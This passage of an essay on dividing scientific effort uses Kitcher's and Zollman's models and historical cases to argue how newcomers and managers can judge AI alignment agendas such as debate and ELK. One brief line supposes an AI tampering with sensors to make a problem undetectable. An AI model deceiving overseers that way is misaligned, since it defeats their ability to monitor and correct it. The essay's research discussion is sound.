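With 20 chemists, p<sub>1</sub> = 0.6, p<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the group has a 59% chance of success if everyone uses the better method. Under the formula, about 12 chemists use the better method and 8 use the other, which raises the chance to 79%.

This can happen even if the chemists are motivated by personal ambition rather than altruism. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Chemists will leave the crowded method as long as their own chances are better elsewhere. With the same numbers, they settle at 15 and 5, which is most of the way to the best arrangement and gives the group a 76% chance of finding the structure.

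Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the scientific practice of rewarding only the first person to make a discovery. He argued that it is especially good at distributing effort among research programs when a second success would add little. Like Kitcher's prize, the rule works through rewards and doesn't require researchers to be stubborn.

Stubbornness plays a larger part in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's models. His simulated scientists always test whichever treatment they think is better and share the results with their contacts. A run of misleading results can lead all of them to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If some scientists are slow to change their minds, the better treatment stays in use long enough for the results to show that it is better. But if they are very stubborn and also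 share little, the group may take so long to agree that in practice it never does.

Some work makes no progress until enough people join. Kitcher pointed out that one person who switches to a neglected method of this kind may achieve nothing, while a laboratory head who brings a whole group along can make the method viable. Irving and several of his AISI colleagues made a similar move when they founded Resolution.

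These models do not establish how a real field should divide its researchers. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page describing work by Ryan Muldoon and a colleague, reports that slightly weakening two of Kitcher's and Strevens's key assumptions changes the results qualitatively. Kitcher also explicitly assumed that everyone can recognize a correct answer, which does not hold in alignment. A method for supervising very capable systems could convince everyone and still fail. Researchers competing for recognition would then spread out among the methods that look promising, which may not be the ones that could work.

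Even where the models hold, they describe what is good for the group. Eight of the 20 chemists should use a method with at most a 30% chance of working, and they can do so without believing in it. Kitcher distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it, and argued that pursuing the weaker theory makes sense only because others are pursuing the stronger one. So an agenda may be well staffed even though its researchers think it is unlikely to succeed.

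### Neural networks and phlogiston

Neural networks are a famous case of research that succeeded through persistence, since suitable hardware took decades to arrive. Through the 1990s and 2000s much of the field preferred other methods, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and a small number of others kept working on neural networks. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the rest of the field soon followed. A student in 2000 who judged ideas by how many people worked on them would have avoided the technology behind today's leading AI systems.

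But that student could have found better evidence than staffing. Banks, which had no interest in anyone's academic reputation, were already using networks developed by LeCun and his colleagues to read checks. Progress was also easy to measure, because researchers could count how many images a program labeled correctly. Alignment researchers have no comparable test for systems more capable than people.

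Continental drift is a harder case. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists calculated that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. They were right that Alfred Wegener had no adequate mechanism, and his theory lacked one for decades. Only a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, continued to develop it. In the 1960s, most geologists came to accept that continents move. Someone who had checked only for progress on the main obstacle would have dismissed a theory that was broadly right.

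An able and committed proponent helped keep a wrong theory alive in the case of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. Almost every chemist in Europe favored the theory in 1774. Antoine Lavoisier then explained burning as a reaction with oxygen, and by the 1790s only a handful of chemists were still trying to revive phlogiston. One of them was Joseph Priestley, who had been among the discoverers of oxygen.

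Kitcher thought that Priestley's persistence was "no bad thing" for chemistry, even if it was unreasonable for Priestley. It did little harm because nearly everyone else had moved on. Bad ideas do more damage when many researchers pursue them, as happened with Piero Anversa's research on heart stem cells.

We also remember Hinton and du Toit because they turned out to be right. Many other people must have defended unfashionable ideas that went nowhere, and few historians write about them. Stubborn minorities are sometimes right, but we can't tell how often from the famous cases.

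### What to ask instead

Newcomers and managers can learn more by asking questions whose answers are likely to differ between sound and unsound agendas. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of sound agendas pass an independent test and only 20% of unsound ones do. If an agenda has survived with its proponent and then passes the test, the estimated chance that it is sound rises from 36% to about 62%, whereas survival added only six points. Each of the four checks leads to a question of this kind.

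The departure test is to check who led the work in the two years after the proponent left, and whether those people kept the method as well as the goal. Author lists usually show this, and also whether output was already falling before the departure. If the proponent has never left, a newcomer can ask the team what they would work on if that person resigned. If most of them would follow the proponent to a new subject, the newcomer would in effect be joining the person rather than the agenda. That may still be a good decision, but the newcomer should then judge the person's record as well as the current project.

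Outside uptake is stronger evidence of an agenda's merit when people independent of its proponent have tested the method where it is most likely to fail. A long list of citations doesn't show that they have. Several outside groups have tested debate and found that it helps judges, but few of their experiments were designed to produce obfuscated arguments. If no outsider has published an unfavorable result, outsiders may have tested the method only under easy conditions.

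The check on published reasons suggests asking what result would make the proponent stop, and whether they have written it down. Barnes's team set a target for judges' accuracy before it finished its experiments, and Christiano described the kind of counterexample that would make him abandon a training strategy. Reasons that people give afterwards are worth less because, as *What just happened?* points out, the future could go in so many ways that researchers can nearly always find one in which their work matters. If no result would make a proponent stop, their continued work is not evidence for the idea.

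One way to check an agenda for progress is to ask what people know about the main obstacle that they did not know two years ago. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes how researchers can avoid this question without noticing. Someone studying ELK realizes that tampering with sensors could make a problem undetectable, sees no way forward, and goes back to an easier version. They may then add an assumption that removes the difficulty, or say that future AI systems will deal with it.

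Simplifying a problem can also be good research. Prover-estimator debate requires arguments to be stable, and stating that condition exactly showed theorists what they still had to solve. So a manager should ask whether anyone is trying to remove the assumption or the team has stopped mentioning it. Negative results count as progress too. Barnes and Christiano learned more about debate by finding an argument they couldn't defeat than they would have by showing again that debate beats a weak baseline.
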